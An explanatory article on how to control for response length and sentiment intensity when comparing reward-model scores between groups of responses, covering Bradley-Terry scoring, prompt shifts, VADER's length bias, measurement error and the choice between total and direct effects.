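# Controlling for response length and sentiment intensity when comparing reward scores across groups of responses

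## Reward scores, response groups and the measurement of length and sentiment

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to grade text. It takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns one number, the reward score. A higher score represents a response that people would be more likely to choose. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so it matters which qualities raise them. A common way to find out is to collect two sets of responses that differ in some respect, such as who wrote them or what opinion they defend, and compare their average scores. But if the responses in one set are also longer or more enthusiastic, the difference in averages may come entirely from length and enthusiasm rather than from the writer or opinion. Controlling for length and sentiment means comparing the two sets as if their responses were equally long and equally emotional.

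How well controlling for length and sentiment intensity works depends on what a reward score is and on how well we can measure them in a text. Length is easy to measure, but sentiment intensity is hard, and one popular measure of it also measures length.

### How a reward model gets its scores

To produce preference data, an annotator (a person or a language model) reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the annotator may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity all at once, but the data records only which response was picked.

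Most developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two steps. Suppose that every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, a positive number, and beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Now write each strength as exp(rᵢ), so that rᵢ can take any value, negative ones included. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, this gives

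P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of winning, a lead of two points to 88 per cent.

Developers build the reward model by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. For each pair in the data, they compute the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The formula has no term for helpfulness or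 truth, so any feature of the text that helps predict the annotators' choices can affect the score, including length and warmth as well as accuracy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of reward scores. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot produces N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In data filtering, developers keep only high-scoring examples for later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust the chatbot itself so that its answers score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the goal of this last procedure as the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point, so a larger β penalizes drift more. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with exclamation marks, this training would tend to make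 the chatbot use more of them.

### Points without a fixed size, prompts without a common zero

Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so best-of-N sampling picks the same answer if every score is multiplied by ten and then increased by three. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) therefore treat a reward model's scale as arbitrary up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. They conclude that a difference in points is informative only within a single model.

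Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point difference in reward corresponds to odds of 73 to 27, but only for a model fitted with this loss alone and for pairs like those it was fitted on. Developers also train reward models on numerical ratings or mixtures of objectives. Even under the pure Bradley-Terry loss, the spread of the scores depends on how consistently the annotators chose and how long the training ran. The same bias measure was four orders of magnitude larger in one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's models than in another, mostly because of scale. A gap of 1.3 points in one reward model and 0.4 in another therefore does not show which model favors one group of responses more strongly.

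A researcher who wants to compare models can count wins instead. Ghazaryan and Dönmez take the share p of pairs in which the response from one side scores higher and report the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when neither side has the advantage. They report a log-odds of −1.012 for one model's scores on female against male pronouns, which means that the version with the female pronoun scored higher in about 27 per cent of pairs. Rescaling the scores does not change the log-odds. However, the measure does not distinguish a model that scores one side slightly higher in every pair from one that scores it much higher. A researcher can also divide the score gap by the standard deviation of the model's own scores, which keeps some information about the gap's size.

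The scale of the reward still matters in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by c while β stays fixed is equivalent to dividing β by c. Training with two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different chatbots.

The lack of a common zero is easier to overlook and does more harm to group comparisons. Take any reward function r and add to it an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt and on nothing else:

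r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, c(x) appears in both scores and cancels out of the difference. The Bradley-Terry probability and the loss therefore stay the same, so no number of same-prompt comparisons can distinguish r from r′. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known under-specification of such preference models. They also prove that r and r′ lead to the same optimal chatbot, so developers can usually ignore this ambiguity.

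Comparisons of average scores across different prompts can depend on c. If group A answers one set of prompts and group B another, replacing r by r′ changes the difference between their average scores by the average of c over A's prompts minus the average of c over B's prompts. The training data do not determine c, so the difference could take any value. If A consists of condolence letters and B of answers about tax, a gap of two points may come entirely from the difference in c between the two kinds of prompt. When both groups answer the same prompts equally often, the two averages of c are equal and cancel.

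The shift appears to be large in real models. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the share of variance in scores that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public collection of prompts with rated answers, this share ran from 0.34 to 0.64 for six open reward models and was about zero for the human ratings of the same answers. Even the three of these models trained on ratings of single responses were far above the human figure, although a loss on ratings, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, penalises an arbitrary shift.

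The prompt-level part of a score carries some information. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, much of the clustering remained, so some of it must come from the responses, because answers to the same question resemble each other. On HelpSteer, an older collection in which human ratings do vary by prompt, the average score for a prompt correlated with its average rating at 0.40 to 0.58. They also tried removing the prompt level by subtracting from each score the average score of twelve freshly generated answers to the same prompt, and then kept the top 30 per cent of all responses. For all six models, human raters had judged these responses less helpful than those selected by raw scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That is a reason to use raw scores when filtering a dataset. It helps less when comparing groups, because the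 researcher would need to know how much of the difference between two sets of prompts is information and how much is accident.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) isolates the prompt's contribution to the score by holding the response fixed and changing only a demographic detail in the prompt. The same response scored higher when the prompt had the white attribute than when it had the black one, by 0.331 for responses that a model had originally written under the white prompt and by 0.153 for those written under the black prompt. If the prompt only added a shift c(x), the two differences would be equal. They are consistent with a shift of about 0.24 plus a bonus of about 0.09 for scoring a response under the prompt it was written for. Having both groups answer the same prompts removes the shift but would not remove such a bonus, because the bonus depends on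 the match between prompt and response.

Annotators could in principle give the scores a common zero point by comparing responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both responses in a comparison to share a prompt. It argues that cross-prompt comparisons can even improve the annotations, because the differences in quality are larger on average. Such a comparison depends on c(x) − c(x′), so enough of them would determine the shifts. However, people may not be able to judge sensibly whether a good sonnet is better than a good tax calculation. Preference data usually pair responses to the same prompt, and for a model trained on such data it is safer to compare the groups within each prompt and then average the differences.

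### Response groups and the raw gap

A response group is a set of candidate responses that share a trait under study. The raw gap between two groups is the difference between their mean reward scores before any adjustment:

raw gap = mean score of group A − mean score of group B

Groups of responses that are defined by one trait may also differ in length and sentiment. For example, a developer might score two chatbots' answers to the same 500 prompts, and one chatbot may well write twice as much as the other and open every answer by praising the question. Similarly, a researcher testing whether a reward model leans politically might collect replies for and against charging drivers to enter a city centre. If a language model writes both sides, it may argue one with passion and the other with qualifications, so the two groups would differ in sentiment intensity as well as opinion.

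Ghazaryan and Dönmez work with texts about different people. One of their sources, WinoGender, contains sentences such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", with "she" and "they" in place of "he". They built 240 pairs for each comparison of two pronouns. Groups like these are almost identical in length and sentiment by construction, although "they" also requires changing "was" to "were" in 34 of the 240 pairs. The groups in their other source, StereoSet, are less closely matched. For the sentence "My professor is a Hispanic man", it has a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. The unrelated sentences average 6.6 words and the stereotypical ones 8.4, so comparing those two groups also means comparing shorter texts with longer ones.

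The choice of groups also matters, because an overall gap near zero may consist of opposite gaps that cancel. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely used reward model, had almost no overall preference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations (log-odds of −0.037). When the same pairs were split by topic, the model favoured the stereotype for gender (−0.560) and the anti-stereotype for race (+0.289).

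### Measuring length

Response length can be measured in characters, words or tokens. Tokens are closest to what the reward model processes, but each family of models divides text into tokens differently, so the same response can have different token counts under two reward models. Word counts are easier to compare between studies. Whatever the unit, the count should cover only the text that reached the model, because text that was cut off cannot affect the score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, cut their inputs off at 4,096 tokens.

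The choice between a plain count and a ratio has larger consequences. Response lengths are lopsided: in a well-known set of human preferences released by the AI company Anthropic, Oprea and Bâra found that the chosen responses averaged 956 characters, with a median of only 739 and a maximum of 10,991. In a plain word count, going from 50 words to 100 is the same step as going from 1,000 to 1,050. The natural logarithm of length makes the first step 0.69 and the second 0.05, which is closer to how a reader would experience them, and it stops a handful of enormous responses from dominating the average. For pairs of responses, researchers can use a relative difference:

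(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This runs from −1 to 1. It gives 0.33 for 200 words against 100, and also for 2,000 against 1,000.

If the reward score rises by a fixed amount each time a response doubles in length, an adjustment that is linear in word count will correct too little for length differences among short responses and too much among long ones. Part of the length effect therefore remains even when length is measured perfectly.

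### Measuring sentiment

Sentiment has a direction, positive or negative, and an intensity, which is how strongly the response expresses the feeling. "Thanks, that helps" and "This is the best question I have heard all year!!!" are both positive, but the second is more intense. A furious refusal is as intense as the second but negative. On a signed scale from −1 to +1, the sign gives the direction and the absolute value gives the intensity. A study needs to record both, because averaging signed scores can hide intensity. If half the responses in a group are strongly positive and half are equally strongly negative, the average is zero, the same as for a group of neutral responses.

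Tone is the sentiment conveyed by how a response is written, as distinct from how pleasant its subject is. A kind answer about arranging a funeral will contain "death", "loss" and "grief", while a sneering answer about a birthday party may contain "happy" and "gift". If the two groups of responses are about different people or events, a researcher who controls for a measure that confuses subject with tone will remove some of the content that the study set out to examine.

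Tools for measuring sentiment include word lists and trained classifiers. Word lists assign a value to each listed word and add up the values. They are fast and transparent but ignore most context, so they can score a text as negative just because it describes a funeral. Trained classifiers are neural networks fitted to texts that people have labelled. They take account of context, but many process only the first few hundred tokens, and their output is usually a probability. This probability reflects how certain the classifier is that a text is positive, rather than how intense the sentiment is, so a plain "I liked it" can score 0.99.

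A language model can also label tone by following written instructions, which is the most practical way to separate tone from subject. Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, has a language model sort tone into five steps from very negative to very positive and tells it to ignore how pleasant the content is. The labels are coarse, though, and can change with the wording of the instructions or from one run to the next. The labelling model and the reward model may also make the same mistakes, since both are language models.

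### A word-list score that grows with length

VADER, a popular tool built by Hutto and Gilbert (2014), combines a list of words rated for sentiment with five rules about grammar and emphasis. In their tests on tweets, it classified sentiment more accurately than individual human raters did (0.96 against 0.84 on F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms). This result may not hold for chatbot responses, which can run to forty sentences, while a tweet has only one or two.

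The program code shows how a score comes about. According to Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the tool looks up the value of each emotional word and then modifies it. An intensifier such as "very" just before a positive word adds 0.293, capital letters in an otherwise ordinary sentence add 0.733, and a negation multiplies the value by −0.74. Exclamation marks add 0.292 each to a positive total, up to four of them. The tool sums everything to a total s and converts the total into what it calls the compound score:

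compound = s / √(s² + 15)

The compound score always lies between −1 and +1. In vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*, "The book was good." has a compound score of 0.4404, which matches the formula's result for a word sum of 1.9.

A friendly passage whose word scores sum to 4 has a compound score of 4 / √31, or 0.72. In a response made of five such passages, the word scores sum to 20.

| Passages joined | Word sum s | Compound score |
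|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.995 |

A reader would find the last passage as warm as the first, but its compound score is 0.98 rather than 0.72 because it is longer. The score of negative text falls as the text gets longer, so measured intensity rises with length in both cases.

Length affects even a text with no slant. If each sentence contributes +2 or −2 at random, the expected total is zero, but the typical distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of the number of sentences, from 4 after four sentences to 20 after a hundred. The signed scores of many such texts still average zero, but their absolute values, which a researcher interested in intensity would use, approach 1 as the texts get longer.

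This distorts a group comparison in two ways. First, if group A writes five times as much as group B with the same warmth per passage, the researcher will record A as both longer and more emotional, and a statistical adjustment may attribute an effect of length to sentiment. Second, real differences in sentiment among long responses almost disappear. Doubling the warmth of a single passage, from a sum of 4 to a sum of 8, raises its score from 0.72 to 0.90, but doubling the warmth of all five joined passages raises the score only from 0.982 to 0.995. Oprea and Bâra found that sentiment scores in Anthropic's preference data clustered near −1 and +1, which is the pattern this kind of formula produces on long texts.

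This also affects the usual cut-off points. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 as a typical threshold for calling a text positive, which corresponds to a word sum of about 2.24. One "good" in a response is not enough to reach it but two are, whether the response has ten words or five hundred.

The modified version of the code that comes with the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a software library for processing text, halves the value of every emotional word before the first "but" and multiplies every later one by 1.5. This is meant to handle sentences like "the plot was good, but the acting was dreadful". Although the rule is sensible within a sentence, a single "but" in the opening line of a long response inflates the sentiment of all the paragraphs below it.

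VADER's documentation describes the compound score as a measure for a given sentence and recommends splitting longer texts into sentences. Averaging the sentence scores avoids the length problem, because the average does not grow when a text adds more sentences with similar scores. To measure intensity, the researcher should average the absolute values of the sentence scores so that praise and blame do not cancel out. VADER also reports the positive, neutral and negative shares of a text. The code weights each emotional word by its strength plus one and each neutral word by one, so repeating a passage does not change the shares, apart from the effects of punctuation. The shares also show mixed feelings. "Today only kinda sux! But I'll get by, lol" has a compound score of 0.22, below the 0.38 of "The book was kind of good", but its positive and negative shares add up to 0.43, compared with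 0.34 for the other sentence.

### What a noisy measure leaves behind

Suppose a researcher has fixed the length problem and has a measure of sentiment intensity that is right on average but has random errors on individual responses. Sentiment is a confounder here because it affects the reward score and differs between the groups, though group membership did not cause that difference. The researcher wants to estimate the adjusted gap, which is the difference in reward score between the groups at equal length and equal sentiment.

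The researcher estimates how many points the score rises per unit of measured sentiment, multiplies that slope by the difference between the groups' average sentiment, and subtracts the product from the raw gap. In the group averages the random errors wash out. In the slope they do not. Some responses that look emotional are merely mismeasured, and they earn no extra reward, so the estimated slope comes out too shallow. It shrinks by a factor called the reliability: the share of the variation in measured sentiment, within a group, that reflects real variation. Too shallow a slope means too small a subtraction, and what survives is

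adjusted gap = content gap + (1 − reliability) × (part of the raw gap due to sentiment)

where the content gap is the difference that would remain under perfect measurement. Say that sentiment alone produces a raw gap of 0.6 points and the content gap is zero. With a reliability of 0.7, the researcher still finds an adjusted gap of 0.18 points and may well report it as a preference about content. More data will not help. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around 0.18.

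Matching responses one to one has the same problem. Suppose the warm group has an average sentiment of 0.8 and the cool group 0.2, and a response from each is paired because the tool scores both at 0.6. Measurement error has probably lowered the warm response's score and raised the cool one's. With the same reliability of 0.7, the true values of such responses average 0.66 and 0.48, so the matched responses still differ by an average of 0.18, or 30 per cent of the original difference between the groups.

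Repeated measurement helps, as long as the errors are independent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two chatbots to score responses and averaged ten ratings from each, and researchers can average tone labels in the same way. Averaging three independent measurements, each with a reliability of 0.7, raises the reliability to about 0.88 and cuts the leftover share from 30 per cent to about 12.

Repeating the measurements does not average out the errors they share, and these errors can make the adjustment too large as well as too small. Suppose two groups of responses have the same even tone, but one is about a war and the other is about a harvest festival. Measuring sentiment with a word list will produce a large difference between them every time. If reward scores do vary with emotional intensity within each group, the researcher will multiply the slope of that relationship by a difference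 in tone that does not exist, and subtract from the raw gap in scores an amount that tone did not cause.

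## What a controlled comparison estimates

Controlling for length and sentiment changes what a comparison between two groups estimates, even when both are measured perfectly. The raw gap describes the responses actually collected, while the controlled comparison describes responses that mostly do not exist, such as group A's answers cut to the length of group B's and rewritten in the same tone. The comparison a researcher needs depends on why the groups differ in length and tone, which the researcher cannot tell from the reward scores alone.

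### From the raw gap to causal effects

Write R for the reward score, and let G be 1 for responses in group A and 0 for those in group B. The raw gap is then

E[R | G = 1] − E[R | G = 0]

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among responses with". Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give an example of how it can mislead: if negative responses happen to have more typos than positive ones, a reward model that ignores sentiment but penalizes typos will seem to favor cheerful text.

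What the researcher wanted to know is the average treatment effect. For each prompt X, imagine two versions of one response, Y(1) with the trait under study and Y(0) without it, alike in every other respect:

average treatment effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

The data contain only one version of each response, so the researcher must either estimate the other version's score from similar responses or produce that version. The result also depends on which responses the average covers. Reber and colleagues point out that the effect among responses that already have the trait can differ substantially from the effect among those that lack it.

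The phrase "alike in every other respect" hides a decision. Take the replies for and against charging drivers to enter a city centre. If the case for the charge takes more words, because the writer has to explain how the scheme works, should the imagined reply on the other side be equally long? The total effect lets length and tone change along with the opinion:

total effect = E[R | do(G = 1)] − E[R | do(G = 0)]

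Here do(G = 1) means that somebody sets the trait, as in an experiment, instead of finding responses that already have it. The controlled direct effect also sets length L and sentiment S to chosen values ℓ and s:

controlled direct effect = E[R | do(G = 1, L = ℓ, S = s)] − E[R | do(G = 0, L = ℓ, S = s)]

Researchers often use "average treatment effect" to mean the total effect. As *RATE* defines the term, it is a total effect if the extra words count as part of the trait and a direct effect if they count among the things held fixed.

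Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, make a similar distinction for texts in general. Funny film scripts tend to be optimistic, so the "natural" effect of humor on an audience includes some effect of optimism. The "isolated" effect is the difference in audience response between funny and unfunny scripts whose other qualities have the same distribution.

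### Splitting the raw gap

Suppose that the score rises by b points per token and by c points per unit of sentiment, at the same rates in both groups:

R = a + d·G + b·L + c·S + e

The constant a is a baseline, d is the difference between the groups at equal length and sentiment, and e collects everything else that moves the score of a single response. When a researcher fits this equation by least squares, e averages zero within each group. The mean score of group A is therefore a + d + b·L₁ + c·S₁, where L₁ and S₁ are that group's mean length and sentiment, and the mean score of group B is a + b·L₀ + c·S₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

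raw gap = d + b·(L₁ − L₀) + c·(S₁ − S₀)

The adjusted gap is d, and the other two terms are the length part and the sentiment part. Measuring the direction and intensity of sentiment separately adds one more term.

This split is only arithmetic, so it is exact for any data, even where straight lines fit badly. For d to also be a controlled direct effect, the slopes would have to measure how the score changes when somebody changes only length or sentiment, and they would have to apply equally to both groups. Both groups would also need responses of similar length and tone.

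### An invented example

In this invented example, chatbots A and B answer the same 400 questions. A's answers average 320 tokens and B's 220. On a scale of tone from 0 (neutral) to 1 (very warm), A averages 0.6 and B 0.3. The fitted slopes are 0.004 points per token and 1.0 point per unit of tone.

| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 2.6 − 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Length part | 100 × 0.004 | 0.4 |
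| Tone part | 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Adjusted gap | 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |

By this estimate, style accounts for nearly all of A's lead. The remaining lead is also sensitive to the slope. With a slope of 0.005 points per token it would be zero, and with 0.006 chatbot B would be ahead by 0.1.

Now suppose a reader finds that 60 of A's 100 extra tokens carry content the questions called for, such as the maximum dose of a medicine or a step that B left out. A researcher who wants to remove only the padding subtracts 40 × 0.004 = 0.16 for length, which leaves a gap of 0.8 − 0.16 − 0.3 = 0.34, more than three times as large as before. If the questions came from people in mourning, so that the warmth was appropriate too, the gap is 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64, even though the responses, scores and slopes are the same in every case.

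Even the figure of 0.34 is correct only if useful tokens and padding add the same reward per token. The model might instead give 0.006 points for each useful token and 0.001 for each token of padding. The 100 extra tokens would still add 60 × 0.006 + 40 × 0.001 = 0.4 points, but only 0.04 of that would come from padding. Removing the padding would then leave a gap of 0.46. A regression on token counts cannot distinguish these cases.

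The same difficulty arises with real data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which two models gave concise, default or detailed answers to medical cases. One model's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and both models' scores rose with length. The benchmark's developers say that the slope of score against length reflects content as well as length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet the grading criteria. They used the slope to adjust ten models' scores but present the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how far the results depend on an assumption.

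### The case for removing length and tone

One side of the main dispute in this field treats length and tone as confounders, meaning that group membership did not cause the differences in them. For example, if a researcher limits one chatbot to 1,000 tokens and another to 300, the resulting difference in length comes from those limits and should not be credited to either chatbot.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, defend a broader version of this view. They treat a response as a combination of content and length, and define length bias as a tendency to score longer responses higher even when they are no more informative. They assume that if two responses are about equally long, any preference between them reflects the quality of their content. If that holds, an equal-length comparison measures preference for content alone.

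A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a reward model could reward length that people do not value. A hidden variable raises both the quality of a response's content and its length, while the simulated human preferences depend only on content quality. The reward model receives an exact measure of length but only a noisy measure of content quality. Because length helps predict content quality, the model learns to reward length, and padding a response then raises its score. In this simulation, removing the effect of length brings the scores closer to the simulated preferences, though the setup guarantees this by construction.

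Length appears to matter this much in practice. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a chatbot with a reward that depended only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that comes from training on a full reward model. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models mainly teach chatbots to produce better content. However, it does not prove that the responses got longer without getting better, because longer responses may also contain more information.

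### The case for leaving them in

The argument against these controls is that length and tone are often mediators, meaning that the trait under study changes them and they change the score. An answer that covers every step of changing a tyre is longer than one that stops halfway because it is more complete. A good letter of condolence is warm. If group A consists of answers by experts, and experts mention exceptions that others forget, comparing A with B at equal length removes some of what expertise contributes.

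Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this mistake overcontrol bias. They argue that adding control variables does not always improve an estimate. To estimate the total effect, a researcher should adjust for common causes of the trait and the outcome, but not for variables on the causal path from the trait to the outcome. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, apply this rule to political advertising. An advertisement that attacks an opponent usually has a negative tone. Because the attack causes the tone, they count the tone as part of what makes the advertisement negative and advise against adjusting for it.

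The best empirical support comes from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which splits the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information, which grows with length. In the main experiments, the language model GPT-4 judged altered versions of its own answers against the standard versions. Detailed answers won more often than standard ones, and concise answers won less often. But repeating the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, brought its win rate below 50 per cent. Answers full of unrelated details lost too. Even when the extra length was informative, the win rate eventually stopped rising. It rose from 20.7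 per cent for answers of up to 200 words to 71.2 per cent at 600 to 800 words, then slipped to 67.0 per cent at 800 to 1,000.

These results rule out the simplest account, in which the judge just rewards a higher word count. The judge could still give a smaller bonus for length, because repetition is a glaring fault and the penalty for it could outweigh that bonus. Hu and colleagues also gave concise, standard and detailed answers to ten reward models, and all ten scored the detailed version highest and the concise one lowest. A preference for length or for information could explain that result, since the detailed answers were both longer and more informative. Concise answers also did poorly with the study's human voters, winning only 10.8 per cent of the votes, compared with 35.2 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking that adjusts for length.

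A more informative answer does not always deserve its higher score. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports on models that judge answers to questions about images. The judges chose the right answer in more than 65 per cent of cases when the more informative answer was misleading in 32 per cent of the pairs, but they did little better than chance when it was misleading in half of them. So the judges often rewarded informativeness rather than correctness, and a researcher who counts all informativeness as quality would miss that.

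Adjusting for a mediator can also bias an estimate of the direct effect if, as Cinelli and colleagues warn, a hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the hidden cause is thoroughness. Each unit of it adds 100 tokens to a response and one point to its score, and nothing else affects the score. Chatbots A and B are equally thorough, but A adds 100 tokens of padding. The raw gap in scores is zero, which is correct. Within each group, though, longer responses score 0.01 points higher per token, so adjusting for length wrongly subtracts a full point from A for its padding. The error arises because, at equal length, a response from A is less thorough than one from B, since part of it is padding.

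The same mechanism may explain a medical puzzle that Cinelli and colleagues describe. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. A light baby whose mother does not smoke must be light for some other reason, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

### Choosing an estimate for the question

Stating the purpose of the comparison resolves much of this dispute. A developer who will use the reward model to pick answers from a pool needs to know which answers will win, even if they win partly because of their length or warmth, so the raw gap on shared prompts is the right figure. A researcher who suspects the model of political bias needs to know whether it would still favor one side if both argued at the same length and in the same tone.

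| Question | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|
| Which group's responses, as they stand, get higher scores? | Raw gap on the same prompts |
| What happens to the score if the trait changes and length and tone change with it? | Total effect |
| Does the trait still matter at a given length and tone? | Controlled direct effect |
| Does the model give points for padding or gushing? | Effect of length or sentiment at fixed content |

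The adjusted gap is meant to estimate the controlled direct effect. It can't show whether a reward model favors padding, though people sometimes read it that way. In the invented chatbots above, the gap can be 0.1 whether the extra tokens are empty or essential. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets the goal for padding that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. The goal is not indifference to length everywhere. The paper also reports that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalize wordy answers.

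Researchers cannot determine whether a length effect is legitimate just by collecting more preference data. Lamparth and colleagues note that length can reflect several mechanisms at once, and that preference data alone cannot fully separate features that cause quality from those that accompany it. They add that subtracting a fitted slope removes an association, which may or may not be the causal contribution of length. Researchers therefore need other evidence, for example from reading a sample of the longer answers to see what the extra words add.

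Where this is uncertain, it helps to report the result both with and without the adjustment. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) does so for an experiment that altered a language model internally. The altered model's replies scored lower on cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of another person's experience). Shorter replies accounted for much of the drop in a language-model judge's scores, but the drop in a separate classifier's scores remained after the adjustment. That classifier reads only the first 64 tokens, so reply length could have little direct effect on its scores.

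Some researchers also report the share of an effect that operates through length. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, word count accounted for 32.6 per cent of the effect on document quality scores in one task and 72.9 per cent in another. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured, such as thoroughness, affects both word count and quality, and the researchers say this assumption may not hold.

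### When the groups do not overlap or the slopes differ

Overlap means that at every length and sentiment in the comparison, a response could have come from either group:

0 < P(G = 1 | L, S) < 1

If all of A's responses are longer than 600 tokens and all of B's are shorter than 200, no response from A is comparable in length to one from B. A regression will still produce an adjusted gap by extending the trend between length and reward within each group to lengths where that group has no responses. The accuracy of that gap depends on whether the trend continues there, and adding more responses in the same length ranges does not help to check this.

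Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write in a less list-heavy style, and the median response shrank from roughly 1,480 characters to 152. The new version also gave investors about 22 percentage points fewer of the warnings that industry rules recommend. Han had both versions write at assigned lengths instead of adjusting for length after the fact. The difference in warnings was then 3 to 5 points at 400 characters and above, and Han could not detect any at 200 characters or below. Assigning lengths estimates the controlled direct effect at each length. However, Han could not confirm afterwards which version had produced each batch of responses.

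Han's results also suggest an interaction, meaning that the gap between the groups changes with response length. The formula for the adjusted gap rules this out by giving both groups the same slope. Suppose instead that A's scores follow 1.0 + 0.004·L and B's follow 1.3 + 0.002·L (again invented numbers). At 100 tokens B leads by 0.1 points, at 150 they are level, and at 400 A leads by 0.5. A single adjusted gap would hide this reversal. The researcher should report the gap at several lengths, or choose the length that matters in use and state it.

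Tone can interact with the group in the same way. Warmth may raise the score of a condolence but lower the score of a legal summary, in which case a single slope for tone would be wrong for both.

### "Everything else equal" in a text

Texts differ in many ways besides length and sentiment. Fong and Grimmer point out that changing a feature like negativity means writing a different text, which will probably differ in other ways as well. They give a made-up example of campaign advertisements, half of them about policy. Negativity lowers turnout by 11 percentage points for policy advertisements and by 5 points for the rest, so its average effect is 8 points. But the negative advertisements are less often about policy, and policy advertisements bring out more voters, so the raw difference in turnout is 10.7 points. Assigning the advertisements to voters at random does not correct this, because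 the imbalance is in the advertisements themselves. Fong and Grimmer also reviewed 29 survey experiments from two leading political science journals and found that in 66 per cent of them, some other feature of the text may have been confounded with the one under study.

Researchers who study reward models have an advantage because the score depends only on the prompt and the response, so whatever confounds a comparison on the same prompts is somewhere in the text. But adjusting for the entire text by feeding all of it to a statistical model fails. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) explains why, using the effect of an email's politeness on how quickly people reply. The full text of an email determines whether it is polite, so among emails with the same text the probability of politeness is either 0 or 1, which means there is no overlap.

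They address this by discarding the part of the text that reveals only whether it is polite and keeping the parts that also depend on other things, such as the topic. They train a language model to predict two outcomes for each email, one as if it were polite and one as if it were rude, and adjust for these two predictions instead of the text. This estimates a form of controlled direct effect if readers always recognize politeness when the writer intends it and the remaining parts of the text occur in both polite and rude emails.

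Any summary of a text involves a compromise. Lin and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between fidelity, meaning how well the summary predicts the outcome, and overlap. A short summary, such as word count and tone, leaves out features that may matter. A long one may identify the group almost perfectly. In their method each response counts in inverse proportion to the probability of its group given the summary, so a response that had only a 1 in 100 chance of belonging to its group counts a hundred times, and a few such oddities can dominate the result. They derive a limit on the error that the omitted features can cause:

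|error| ≤ σ · ν · C₁ · C₂

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the group and the summary, and ν measures how large the weights are. The researcher guesses how much the omitted features would add to the prediction of the outcome (C₁) and to the weights (C₂). A richer summary tends to lower σ and raise ν. An adjusted gap that is small compared with σ · ν could easily have the wrong sign.

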